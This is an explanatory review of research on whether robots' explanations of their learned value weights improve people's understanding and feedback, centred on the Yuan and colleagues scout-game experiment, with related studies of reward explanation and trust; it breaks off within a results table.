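# How a robot's explanations affect what people understand of it and the feedback they give

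## What a person needs to know about a robot that is learning their priorities

Robots often have to learn what people want while already working for them. In one approach, the robot proposes a plan, the person accepts or rejects it, and the robot uses the answer to update its estimate of the person's priorities. Researchers in human-robot interaction have asked whether the robot should also explain its plans, so that the person can see what it has learned and correct it, and whether long explanations help more than short ones.

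*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that illustrates the difficulty. Three robot scouts have to cross dangerous ground that their human commander knows only through their reports. They have to balance four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters on this mission. In the simplest version of the game, the commander reads "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory", sees a blue line on the map, and has to press accept or reject.

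Suppose the scout's route runs past a suspicious device without stopping. The scout may be putting speed first, or it may give devices plenty of weight and be heading for a larger group of them further on. The commander can judge the route to some extent but cannot see what the scout is trying to achieve, and so cannot tell whether rejecting the route would correct a mistaken priority or discourage a sound one.

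The blue line is a *proposal*, a plan that the robot submits for acceptance or rejection before acting. The commander's answer is *feedback*, a word that covers whatever the person sends back for the robot to learn from, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations of the task. An *explanation* is what the robot adds about its reasons for a proposal or about what it currently values. The priorities themselves take the form of *value weights*, numbers that state how much each goal matters and that sum to 1. To score a plan, the robot multiplies each goal's weight by the amount the plan would contribute to that goal, and adds up the results:

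score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

where each w is a weight and each f a contribution.

This is a narrow use of the word "values". McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably; they would themselves keep "values" for the most general and abstract level. By that standard, value weights are closer to preferences among goals. The review also gathers evidence that people are poor at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers, which is a practical reason for letting a robot learn from reactions instead of asking for four figures. (Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the weights and keeping them on the commander's screen.)

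### Three sets of weights

The *robot's value estimate* is its current guess at the person's true weights, which it uses to plan. The *user's model of the robot* is what the person believes that estimate to be. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) treats the difference between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned as a separate problem from whether the robot has learned the right thing.

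Suppose the commander has twice watched a scout pick up gold and now wrongly believes that the scout's main priority is collecting resources rather than saving time.

| | Devices | Exploration | Time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's true weights | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Robot's value estimate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| User's model of the robot | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

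If the scout displays its weights and the commander learns them, the bottom row becomes a copy of the middle one. The commander now understands the scout perfectly, but the scout's estimate is as wrong as before, and it will keep hurrying past devices until some feedback changes that estimate. Suppose instead that the scout displays nothing, the commander rejects a few fast routes because they ignore devices, and the middle row changes until it matches the top. The scout has now learned the mission, but the commander still expects it to go after gold and so has its ranking of the goals exactly backwards, which is worse than at the start.

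In a study by Yuan and colleagues, scouts that gave no explanations improved their estimates of the commanders' priorities, but the commanders' understanding of the scouts did not improve. Fuller explanations helped commanders understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but the researchers detected no gain in what the scouts learned.

The user's model of the robot can also become more accurate by luck. A user who assumes that the robot shares her priorities will be wrong at first and right later if the robot learns well, even though she has learned nothing about the robot.

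All of this treats the person's weights as the standard the robot should reach, but not every study does. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the human and the robot each have their own reward function, and there is no true one to recover.

### Teaching a robot that interprets

Older methods made little use of the user's understanding of the robot. In inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for inferring what someone wants from what they do, the person acts as though the robot were not there. The robot watches her, assumes that she performs the task about as well as possible, and infers the reward that would make her behaviour sensible, where "reward" means a numerical score for how well things go by her own standards.

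*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem of learning a person's priorities as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules don't explicitly include either.

In a small example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making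 one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For someone who prefers staples, the mixed pair is better overall when 1 + 50 is more than 92(1 − θ), which is true when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45). By symmetry, for someone who prefers paperclips, it is better when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55). A person who cared only about the immediate result would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

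The calculation depends on her knowing what the robot would conclude from each choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any such game has a best pair of strategies in which what the robot has seen matters only through its current belief about the reward. A good teacher therefore has to keep track of that belief. Their proof lets the two players agree on their strategies beforehand, which a person and a robot in a kitchen have not done.

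*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational human with a model from cognitive science. The human in this model is pedagogic, meaning that she considers how her actions will change the robot's belief. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it assumes she does this when it interprets her actions. In one scenario, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits for a turn. The pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning observes the same wait but continues with salad. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the computation to larger games, where waiting is again a signal.

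With four possible recipes, the pragmatic robot and a simulated pedagogic human cooked the right one 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent under the standard method. The simulated human chose fairly carefully in that test. When Fisac and colleagues made its choices more random, success fell to 70 per cent and then to 29, hardly better than the standard method's 24.

A person cannot observe the robot's belief, but she might learn it from an explanation. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can compute the belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her mistakes about it as part of the randomness in her choices. This is probably too optimistic, because a commander who has wrongly decided that a scout is after gold will err in the same direction round after round, and random noise does not capture that.

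### From explanation to learning

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people may be unable to track a robot's beliefs over a whole interaction, so the robot should report its current understanding of the reward. A person who sees the gaps in that understanding can then teach more efficiently. The explanation is meant to improve the person's model of the robot, so that they give better feedback and the robot's value estimate moves closer to the true weights.

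Sanneman and Shah were proposing an experiment, so they had no data on the chain as a whole. The studies that Habibian and colleagues reviewed offer encouraging evidence for parts of it. When a robot reveals what it is unsure of, people can focus their teaching on that. For example, a person who learns that a self-driving car is uncertain about merging can demonstrate merging instead of driving at random. But Habibian and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear if and when a human teacher and a robot learner come to understand each other.

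Any link can fail. For example, a person can misread an explanation, as Habibian and colleagues warn. The commander might learn that a route saves time and conclude that the scout puts time first, when the scout saved time on that stretch of ground only because doing so meant giving up little else.

An accurate model of the robot may also not change the feedback a person gives. Sanneman and Shah point out that people who understand every weight may still be unable to work out a plan from the weights or use them in their own task. And if a commander can only accept or reject a route, she will reject the one past the device after learning that the scout overvalues time, but she might well have rejected it anyway.

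Even careful feedback can leave a robot unsure what a person values. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. *Feedback quality* therefore has to refer to how far the feedback moves the robot's value estimate towards the person's true weights, not to how much thought went into it.

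An explanation could also improve a person's feedback without improving their model of the robot. If the commander learns that a route saves time but leaves two devices unchecked, she can judge the proposal on its merits, whatever she believes about the weights behind it. An experiment that measured only what the robot learned could not show whether the explanation worked by improving the user's model, so it has to measure that model separately.

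### Kendall's tau

Yuan and colleagues scored both gaps with *Kendall's tau*, a measure of agreement between two rankings. To compare two sets of value weights, one ranks the goals by weight in each set, then checks whether the two rankings put each pair of goals in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs, which is six for four goals. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

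If a robot's only mistake is putting time above exploration, one pair is reversed and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The hurried scout in the table puts time above both devices and exploration. This reverses two pairs, so its tau against the true weights is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

Tau is easier to picture as the share of pairs of goals in the right order. If no goals tie and that share is p, then tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (tau + 1)/2. Yuan and colleagues report values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the scouts' estimates in groups that received different amounts of explanation. These correspond to 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so 0.2 is only modestly better than chance.

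The percentages are approximate because some of the assigned weights contain ties. Two of the seven sets that Yuan and colleagues used have two equally important goals, and such a pair has no correct order. Without ties, one comparison of four goals can score only 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 or the corresponding negative numbers, so a figure such as 0.4 is best read as a summary over many games.

Tau also ignores the size of the weights, which can change what the robot chooses. A robot might estimate the weights as 0.28 for devices, 0.26 for exploration, 0.24 for time and 0.22 for resources. Its ranking matches the true one in the table, so tau is 1. The robot might be offered a detour that gains one unit on devices and loses one and a half on time. Under the true weights the detour is worth 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the person would want it. Under the robot's estimate it is worth 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08,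 so the robot would reject it. Researchers often measure this kind of error with regret, which Habibian and colleagues describe as the difference between the reward from the best possible behaviour and the reward from the behaviour the robot has learned.

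## An experiment with no explanation, a brief one and a full one

In an experiment with the scout game, Yuan and colleagues gave one group of players no explanations, a second group brief ones and a third group full ones. The scouts chose their routes and learned from the answers in the same way in every group, so any systematic difference in the results should come from the explanations.

### The game and its three versions

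The map is a square of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts start in the bottom right corner and have to reach the top left. The contents of a tile stay hidden until a scout comes close. Each player received one of seven sets of weights at random. In four sets one goal dominates, in two sets two goals matter equally, and the last gives weight to every goal except resources. The scouts initially give each goal a weight of 0.25.

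In each round, all three scouts propose a route, and the player accepts or rejects each one separately. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. After a rejection, it updates its estimate and follows a new plan without asking the player. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule so that players could not steer the scouts by rejecting routes until the right one came up.

The scouts always propose the route that looks best under their current estimate, even when another route would reveal more about the player's priorities. Yuan and colleagues feared that scouts would look unreliable if they kept asking about the plans they were least sure of. Each proposal shows which route the scouts currently rate best, so even a player who gets no explanation has some evidence about the scouts' values.

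The group without explanations read only the proposal. For the brief-explanation group, the proposal also gave the route's main benefit, for example that it ranked in the top 1 per cent of the routes sampled for saving time. The full-explanation group read this too, and had a separate panel showing what the plan gained and gave up (such as saving time but exploring and collecting less) and how the scouts' weights had changed. Yuan and colleagues emphasise the trade-offs when they discuss why the full explanation helped. The information about the weights is closer to what they asked the players to estimate, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the trade-offs because the panel added both at once.

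The wording also varied within groups. After each round, players rated their satisfaction with the proposals and explanations. The system had a set of sentence templates, each tagged with features such as whether it names a target or compares the route with an alternative. It treated the player's taste in explanations as a hidden state that could change during the game, estimated that state from the ratings, and filled in the template that best suited the player. It could also switch to a shorter form of a message it had already sent. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on chimpanzees, some of which come to invite play with a stylised raised arm, a gesture that began as the start of a blow.

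Two players in the full-explanation group may therefore have read quite different texts. The ratings also push the system towards explanations that people like, which may not be the ones they learn most from.

Every second round, players set four sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. Every fifth round, they answered questions about trust and one that checked whether they were paying attention. The scouts did not use any of these answers. Players in every group saw the sliders, which probably made even those without explanations think harder about the scouts' priorities.

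The players were psychology students at two Californian universities who took part for course credit. After an introduction and a test on the rules, 167 remained: 56 without explanations, 53 with brief ones and 58 with full ones. Yuan and colleagues removed 19 who failed an attention check during the game, which left 148 (49, 47 and 52). They then removed 13 more whose alignment scores were outliers, which left 135 players, 45 in each group.

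### What the scouts learned

The scouts' estimates agreed best with the players' true weights in the two groups that read explanations.

| | No explanation | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against true weights (tau) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average rounds played | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes played | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| Seconds per round | 81 | 82 | 120 |

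Yuan and colleagues tested the differences in tau with an analysis of variance, which gives a number, F, that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. If the groups did not really differ, F would be around 1. It was 19.1 a quarter of the way through the game, 14.2 halfway through, 12.0 at three quarters and 11.6 at the end. Each time, the p value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the groups did not differ, was below 0.001. These F values imply that a player's group accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in the scouts' scores at the quarter mark and 15 per cent at the end.

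Players were randomly assigned to the explanations they read, and the scouts' learning rule stayed the same, so the extra learning must have come through the players' acceptances and rejections. This is good evidence that a single sentence of explanation can improve feedback. The scouts' scores also rose over the game in the group without explanations (p = 0.007).

Yuan and colleagues report no difference between brief and full explanations here. They conclude that the amount of detail may have little effect on how people accept and reject proposals, as long as the explanation gives enough context to justify what the robot intends to do. They suggest that the game may have used up the players' attention, or that yes-or-no answers were too coarse to show what the players had learned.

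The choice of missions may also have contributed, because one goal dominated in four of the seven. A player whose mission is mostly about time can accept any route that the brief explanation recommends for saving time and reject most others. Knowing that the route also gives up some gold would rarely change her answer, so a brief explanation often contained nearly everything she needed. Missions with several goals of similar importance would be a harder test of brief explanations.

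The brief sentence added about a second per round, while the full explanation added nearly 40 seconds and made the game 44 per cent longer than the brief one did. A player with brief explanations could have given about seven more rounds of feedback in the time that a full-explanation game took. That is a lot of time to give up if the only aim is to teach the scouts, but it may be worthwhile if the player also needs to know what they are doing.

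### What the players understood

Yuan and colleagues measured players' understanding by comparing their slider settings with the weights the scouts were using at that moment. Players who received explanations improved between the start and the end of the game (p = 0.002 for brief and 0.007 for full), while those who received none did not (p = 0.78). From the halfway point onwards, the three groups differed (F = 7.6, 8.3 and 10.5).

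Players with full explanations understood the scouts better than players with brief ones at the halfway point (p = 0.019), at three quarters (p = 0.030) and at the end (p = 0.031). At all three points, they also understood the scouts better than players without explanations (p < 0.001 each time). Players with brief explanations understood the scouts better than players without explanations only at the end (p = 0.026).

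BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), a summary from the Beijing institute where some of the researchers work, gives a simpler account in which the robots aligned with the user a quarter of the way into the game and users could gain an accurate view of the robots about halfway. The halfway figure applies only to full explanations. Scores with brief explanations settled three quarters of the way through, and players without explanations never improved. The scouts' scores levelled off at the quarter mark, but a quarter or more of the pairs of goals were still in the wrong order.

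The gap between full and brief explanations is about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals in a group vary). If one player were picked at random from each group, the one with full explanations would have the better understanding roughly 63 per cent of the time. The gap between full explanations and none at the end is over twice as large, at 1.1 standard deviations.

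Yuan and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests they ran. This matters little within any one stage of the game, because with only three groups, comparing pairs only after a significant overall test keeps the risk of a false positive close to the usual 5 per cent. But they also tested at several stages, and none of the three comparisons between full and brief explanations would pass the most common strict correction for three tests, which requires a p value below 0.017.

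That correction is too strict for repeated measurements of the same people, because their scores at one stage largely predict their scores at the next. But this also makes the three p values closer to one finding observed three times than to three separate findings. The evidence that full explanations have an advantage over brief ones is therefore moderately strong, and the evidence that they have an advantage over no explanation is much stronger.

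### Players who assume that the scouts agree with them

The previous section described a user who seems to understand a robot only because she assumes it shares her priorities. In the scout game, such a player could copy the true weights from her screen onto the sliders, and her tau would then equal the scouts' own. The scouts learned more in the groups with explanations, so copying would produce higher scores there. Players in those groups would then seem to understand the scouts better, even if nobody had learned anything about them.

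Yuan and colleagues do not test for this. The estimate that follows is an original one, worked out from their published statistics.

If every player copied, the groups would differ in apparent understanding by as much as the scouts' scores did: 0.2 between none and brief, 0.1 between brief and full, and 0.3 between none and full. Yuan and colleagues do not state the players' average taus in their text, but their test results imply that the actual differences at the end of the game were 0.49, 0.47 and 1.10 standard deviations. Comparing the two sets of numbers requires the standard deviation of the players' scores, which would be about 0.3 if players varied as much as the scouts did and 0.49 if they ranked the four goals at random. The ranges below cover standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.5.

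| Difference in players' understanding at the end | Share explained if every player copied | Share explained if half did |
|---|---|---|
| Brief over none | 80 per cent to all | 40 to 70 per cent |
| Full over brief | 45 to 70 per cent | 20 to 35 per cent |
| Full over none | 55 to 90 per cent | 25 to 45 per cent |

The players probably did not all copy. If they had, their answers would have differed most clearly between groups at the quarter mark, as the scouts' scores did. But Yuan and colleagues report differences between the groups of players only from the halfway point. It is harder to rule out that half the players copied, because the other half's answers could have hidden the early difference.

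If about half did copy, then copying accounts for perhaps half of the apparent benefit of brief explanations over none, but most of the benefit of full explanations over brief ones is real. Copying explains less of the second difference because the scouts' scores in those two groups were fairly similar. The finding that full explanations improved understanding more than brief ones is therefore better supported than the finding that brief explanations improved it compared with none, which already depended on a single significant result at the end of the game.

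A better way to separate copying from understanding is to score players only on the pairs of goals that the scouts currently have in the wrong order. A player who copies her own weights will get all of those pairs wrong, while one who has learned from the explanations should get most of them right.

### How large a benefit the experiment could have missed

The experiment did not detect that a full explanation helped the scouts learn more than a brief one, but it could easily have missed a modest difference. With 45 players per group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The published averages and F value imply that the standard deviation of the scouts' final scores was about 0.3, so the difference would have to be about 0.18 in tau. That is nearly as large as the difference of 0.2 between a brief explanation and none.

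The average was higher with full explanations than with brief ones, at 0.5 against 0.4. Using the standard deviation above, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.23, though these figures are rough because the published averages have only one decimal place. The extra detail may therefore have done nothing for the scouts' learning, or it may have more than doubled the gain from a brief explanation. If the true benefit were 0.1, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. A reliable test would need around 140 players per group.

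This also weakens the contrast between understanding and learning that makes the experiment interesting. Full explanations beat brief ones by about 0.5 standard deviations for the players' understanding and, on these figures, by about 0.3 for the scouts' learning. Only the first difference is statistically significant, but the two are fairly close. Showing that detail helps understanding more than it helps learning would require comparing the two effects directly, and Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

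Removing outliers has the opposite effect. Yuan and colleagues excluded players whose alignment scores, at any stage of the game, fell outside the middle half of scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half. They therefore excluded players based on the result the experiment was supposed to measure, and the effect is lopsided because tau cannot exceed 1. If the middle half of a group ran from 0.33 to 0.67, for example, the cut-offs would be −0.17 and 1.17, so the rule could remove only players with low scores.

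The rule removed four players without explanations, two with brief explanations and seven with full ones. If the excluded players in the last two groups all had scouts with a tau of −0.33, including them would lower the full-explanation average from 0.50 to 0.39 and the brief-explanation average from 0.40 to 0.37, almost eliminating the difference. This is only an illustration, because Yuan and colleagues do not report how many players were excluded on each measure, and some of these players may have been outliers in how well they understood the scouts.

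Tied weights create a further problem. Suppose a mission gives one goal a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Only three of the six pairs of goals then have a correct order. The scouts will almost never estimate two weights as exactly equal, so they will put the other three pairs in some order too. The usual version of tau for tied rankings multiplies the number of ordered pairs in one ranking by the number in the other and divides by the square root of the result, here √(3 × 6) = 4.24. A scout that orders all three untied pairs correctly therefore scores only 3/4.24 = 0.71, although it has learned the full ranking.

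It is unclear from the main paper's description of the missions whether the lesser goals had equal weights, or which version of tau the researchers used. If the weights were tied in most missions, an average of 0.5 would be much closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, and there would have been less room for full explanations to produce an advantage.

Yuan and colleagues inferred the quality of the feedback from what the scouts ended up believing, rather than measuring it directly. This inference is sound when two groups of scouts learn different amounts, because an explanation can affect the scouts only through the players' answers. It is weaker when two groups learn about the same amount. Players with full explanations might have given better answers that the learning rule could not use, or different answers that happened to be equally useful. A more direct measure would be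 how often players accepted good routes and rejected bad ones, as judged by their true weights.

The researchers also did not establish whether better-informed scouts did a better job, leaving the effect of alignment on task performance to future work. As the detour example in the previous section showed, a scout can rank every goal correctly and still turn down a route that the player would want.

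### Trust

Players also answered questions about how confident they were in the scouts and to what extent they expected the scouts' actions to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in their answers. This is surprising at first, because the scouts in the explanation groups had learned more and the players understood them better.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reach the far corner eventually and are unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake on the way. Players may have trusted them for that reason alone. They also suggest that trust depends partly on a robot's social intelligence, which may not show much in a short game.

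Later work on risk makes the first explanation more plausible. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a game in which a soldier searches a series of sites for threats. At each site, a robot recommends either going straight in, which is fast, or waiting for an armoured vehicle, which is safe. The soldier and the robot may give different weights to health and time. In computer simulations, a robot with weights that differed from the soldier's lost the soldier's trust when threats were common but kept it when they were rare.

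Bhat and colleagues then had 24 students play three missions each, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites. Players' trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.65 when the robot learned their weights and adopted them, 0.45 when it learned their weights but kept using its own, and 0.42 when it did not learn at all. Players followed the adapting robot's advice at about 36 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others.

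On this account, alignment affects trust when a mistake would hurt, and a mistake in the scout game was unlikely to do so. But Bhat and colleagues tested people only at the high level of risk. Their claim about low risk rests on simulated people whose trust rises whenever the robot's recommendation turns out at least as well as the alternative by their own standards, and that assumption partly produces the result. The students in their study also acted on their own preferences, whereas the scouts' commanders pursued weights that a computer had given them, and people may more easily forgive a robot for getting someone else's priorities wrong.

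Bhat and colleagues did not vary explanations either. Their experiment supports the idea that a robot's values can affect trust when the stakes are high, but it cannot show whether explaining those values would have the same effect.

Questionnaires can also miss differences in how people treat a robot. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022) describes a study in which 202 people watched simulated robots demonstrate how far they could reach. People's ratings of how easily they could tell where a robot could reach correlated only weakly (0.11) with their accuracy. Their reported reliance on the robot had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well they relied on it in a shared task. The scout players might likewise have reported similar trust but differed in when they were willing to leave a scout alone.

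### Other evidence from the same game

An earlier version of the experiment gives some support to the finding that explanations help scouts learn. *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021) reports that, among 35 players of the scout game, the scouts' weights came closer to the true ones as the game went on when players received explanations than when they received only proposals. Edmonds treated each set of weights as a point in space and measured the straight-line distance between the two points. Unlike tau, this measure takes account of the size of the weights and is not affected by ties. It is reassuring that the two measures agree, though the sample was small.

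Edmonds also had some players infer the scouts' weights and others predict which goal each scout would pursue next. A commander in the field would probably care more about predicting goals, but the 2022 experiment used only the weight task.

Edmonds co-authored the 2022 paper, so this is not an independent replication. Gao, another co-author, included the 2022 study as a dissertation chapter but added no separate test of it. Searches for the paper's title and the dataset's identifier found no replication by another group and no reanalysis, although one could exist under a different name.

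The researchers published their data and code as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). If the files contain each player's answers round by round, anyone could add the 13 excluded players back, compare the acceptances and rejections directly, and check how many players copied their own weights onto the sliders. Testing whether full explanations give the scouts a small extra benefit would still require a larger experiment.

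## Stating a robot's values or showing them in its behaviour

The full explanation in the scout experiment was longer than the brief one, but it also contained different kinds of information, including what a route gave up and how the scouts' weights had changed. It may therefore have helped players understand more because of its content rather than its length. A short explanation can also be informative, since the most direct way to tell someone a robot's weights for four goals is to list four numbers.

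### One choice between two routes

The hurried scout from the first section currently gives time a weight of 0.40, devices 0.30, exploration 0.20 and resources 0.10. It has to choose between two routes. The fast route saves one more unit of time, the slow route covers one more unit of devices, and the routes are otherwise the same. The fast route scores higher by 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the scout proposes it.

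The scout could justify the proposal by citing its main benefit, explain the trade-off, let the commander watch what it chooses in several places, or state its weights. One way to compare these options is to calculate what share of all possible sets of weights would remain consistent with each, if every set were equally likely at the start.

| What the commander learns | What follows about the weights | Sets of weights left | What stays open |
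|---|---|---|---|
| The route saves time | Nothing for certain | All | Whether time matters at all |
| The route gains one unit of time and gives up one of devices | Time outweighs devices | One half | How far it does so, and where the other goals rank |
| The scout makes that choice, but elsewhere gives up one unit of time for two of devices | Time outweighs devices by less than two to one | One sixth | Where the other goals rank |
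| The four weights | Everything | One | What the scout will do on ground she cannot see |

The first row looks odd because a scout that says "this route saves time" often does value time, and most people would assume it does. But a scout that places no value on speed would propose the same route if it were also the best one for devices.

A stated sacrifice rules out that possibility, and larger sacrifices narrow the range of possible weights further. If the scout gave up one unit of exploration and one unit of resources to save one unit of time, its weight on time would have to exceed the other two weights combined, which is true of only a quarter of all possible sets of weights.

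The one sixth in the third row comes from time's share of the combined weight on time and devices. This share is initially equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first choice puts it above 1/2 and the second puts it below 2/3, which leaves a range 1/6 wide.

Watching choices is this informative only if the commander can see what each route offered, including the one the scout turned down. In the scout game she cannot, because the scouts do the exploring. This is probably part of why players without explanations did not get better at estimating the weights, even though they saw about 46 proposals each. The scouts' weights also changed as they learned, so the early proposals were soon out of date.

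Stated weights give the most information about the scout's values but are less useful for judging a particular route. A commander who knew only the weights would realise that the scout overvalues time, but not whether this makes the chosen route worse. She could work that out from the trade-off, because by her own weights of 0.40 for devices and 0.20 for time, the fast route is worse by 0.20.

### Describing the reward or demonstrating it

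Sanneman and Shah classify explanations of a robot's reward in a similar way. "Feature space" explanations describe the things the reward depends on and how much weight each one has. They can list every weight or only the most important ones, or they can combine several features into a broader one, which Sanneman and Shah call an abstraction. For example, the scouts could merge devices and exploration into "gathering information".

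"Policy space" explanations show how the robot acts. A robot might demonstrate the routes it rates best and worst, or show what it does at a few moments when a wrong move would have serious consequences. It can also show how much each goal contributes to the value it expects from an action, a technique known as reward decomposition.

Reward decomposition is the closest of these to the scouts' panel of gains and costs. Suppose the fast route offers two units of time saved and one of devices, and the slow route offers one of time saved and two of devices. The scout would credit the fast route with 0.80 for time and 0.30 for devices, and the slow route with 0.40 and 0.60. The commander can see why it prefers the fast route. But each credit is a weight multiplied by an amount, so she can work out the weight on time only if she also knows how much time the route saves.

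*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bars of this kind on 124 people who watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. Participants saw the bars, saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is attending to, both, or neither. Only those who saw both had a significantly better understanding than the control group, which saw neither. Perhaps people needed to know what the agent was looking at before its expected gains made sense. But two displays also contain more information than one, the same problem as in the scout experiment. With about 31 people per treatment, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from either display alone.

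Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the reward to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complicated ones, where people would struggle to keep many weights in mind. Their paper *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations for rewards with different numbers of features. As expected, people understood rewards with more features less well, but stating the reward directly was effective however many features it had. Abstractions were the next most effective, and were easier to work with when there were many features.

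This is fairly strong support for simply giving people the weights when they can recognise the features. Giving them the weights doesn't help when the features mean nothing to a human, which Sanneman and Shah acknowledge can happen with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act by trial and error.

A robot can also get better feedback by describing something than by demonstrating it. Merker and colleagues (2026) found that people gave a robot more informative demonstrations after it named the features it was unsure about than after they had only watched it move.

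### Choosing which behaviour to show

People will often have to learn a robot's values from its behaviour. A passenger in a self-driving car sees it brake and merge, but is unlikely to study a list of the weights in its objective. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) argue that she needs a good enough feel for the car's trade-offs to anticipate what it will do next, even if she couldn't write its objective down.

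An observer can learn little about a car's values from most of its driving. A car alone on a motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit, whether it values safety or progress more. A car that has to merge next to another vehicle must either speed up and cut in or slow down and follow, and the observer can learn much more from that choice.

Huang and colleagues wrote a program that picks informative situations from 21,216 simulated ones. The program swaps the roles in inverse reinforcement learning. It models how a person infers the car's weights from its behaviour, then looks for the examples that would make her most confident in the right weights. For a perfect observer, one example was enough, because any other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. People can't detect such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of an imperfect observer. The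 most successful assumes that she rules out a set of weights only if it would have put the car on a path visibly far from the one she saw.

Huang and colleagues tested the examples on 191 people, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and picked the path that best matched the car's driving style from four options. They also rated their confidence, and confidence in a wrong answer lowered their score. Examples chosen for the imperfect observer produced better scores than the single example chosen for the perfect one (p = 0.025). This p value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers had already used the same participants' scores to select the best of five models. The improvement over a sequence of eight random situations was not significant (p = 0.23).

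People who had seen the car merge in front of others but never behind were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither kind of merge. They apparently concluded that the car always cut in. A commander who only sees the scout take the fast route could similarly conclude that it never stops for devices, even though it would stop for two.

The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03). Huang and colleagues then tried a score that added points for examples of the right manoeuvre and subtracted points when people had seen only the opposite one, and its correlation with performance was 0.83. They devised the score after noticing the pattern, and both correlations come from a handful of example sets, so neither figure is very reliable. But there is also a logical reason to find it plausible that the choice of examples matters more than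 their number. If a scout makes the same choice ten times, half of all sets of weights are still possible, and a single choice that goes the other way rules out most of those.

In a follow-up, Huang and colleagues made sure people saw both manoeuvres in each type of situation. Examples that did this and also suited the imperfect observer beat the random sequence (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered both manoeuvres did not (p = 0.159). The first result would not be significant after correction for multiple tests, as the researchers more or less concede.

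### Trust ratings and predictions

Asking people whether they understand or trust the robot is the easiest way to find out whether an explanation worked, though Gao's study of reaching robots gives some reason to doubt their answers. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared trust ratings with predictions for several kinds of explanation.

In one study, researchers used a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. They divided 150 people into five groups, who all watched one video of the robot succeeding and one of it failing. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw a live display of the robot's planned actions, such as grasp, push and twist. The third saw a display of the forces on its gripper instead, and the fourth saw both displays. The fifth read a short summary at the end of each video, which named the actions that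 had mattered most.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without an explanation and at several points predicted the robot's next action.

| Explanation | Trust, compared with video only | Prediction, compared with video only |
|---|---|---|
| Planned actions | Higher (p = 0.027) | Higher (p = 0.004) |
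| Forces | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Planned actions and forces | Higher (p = 0.019) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
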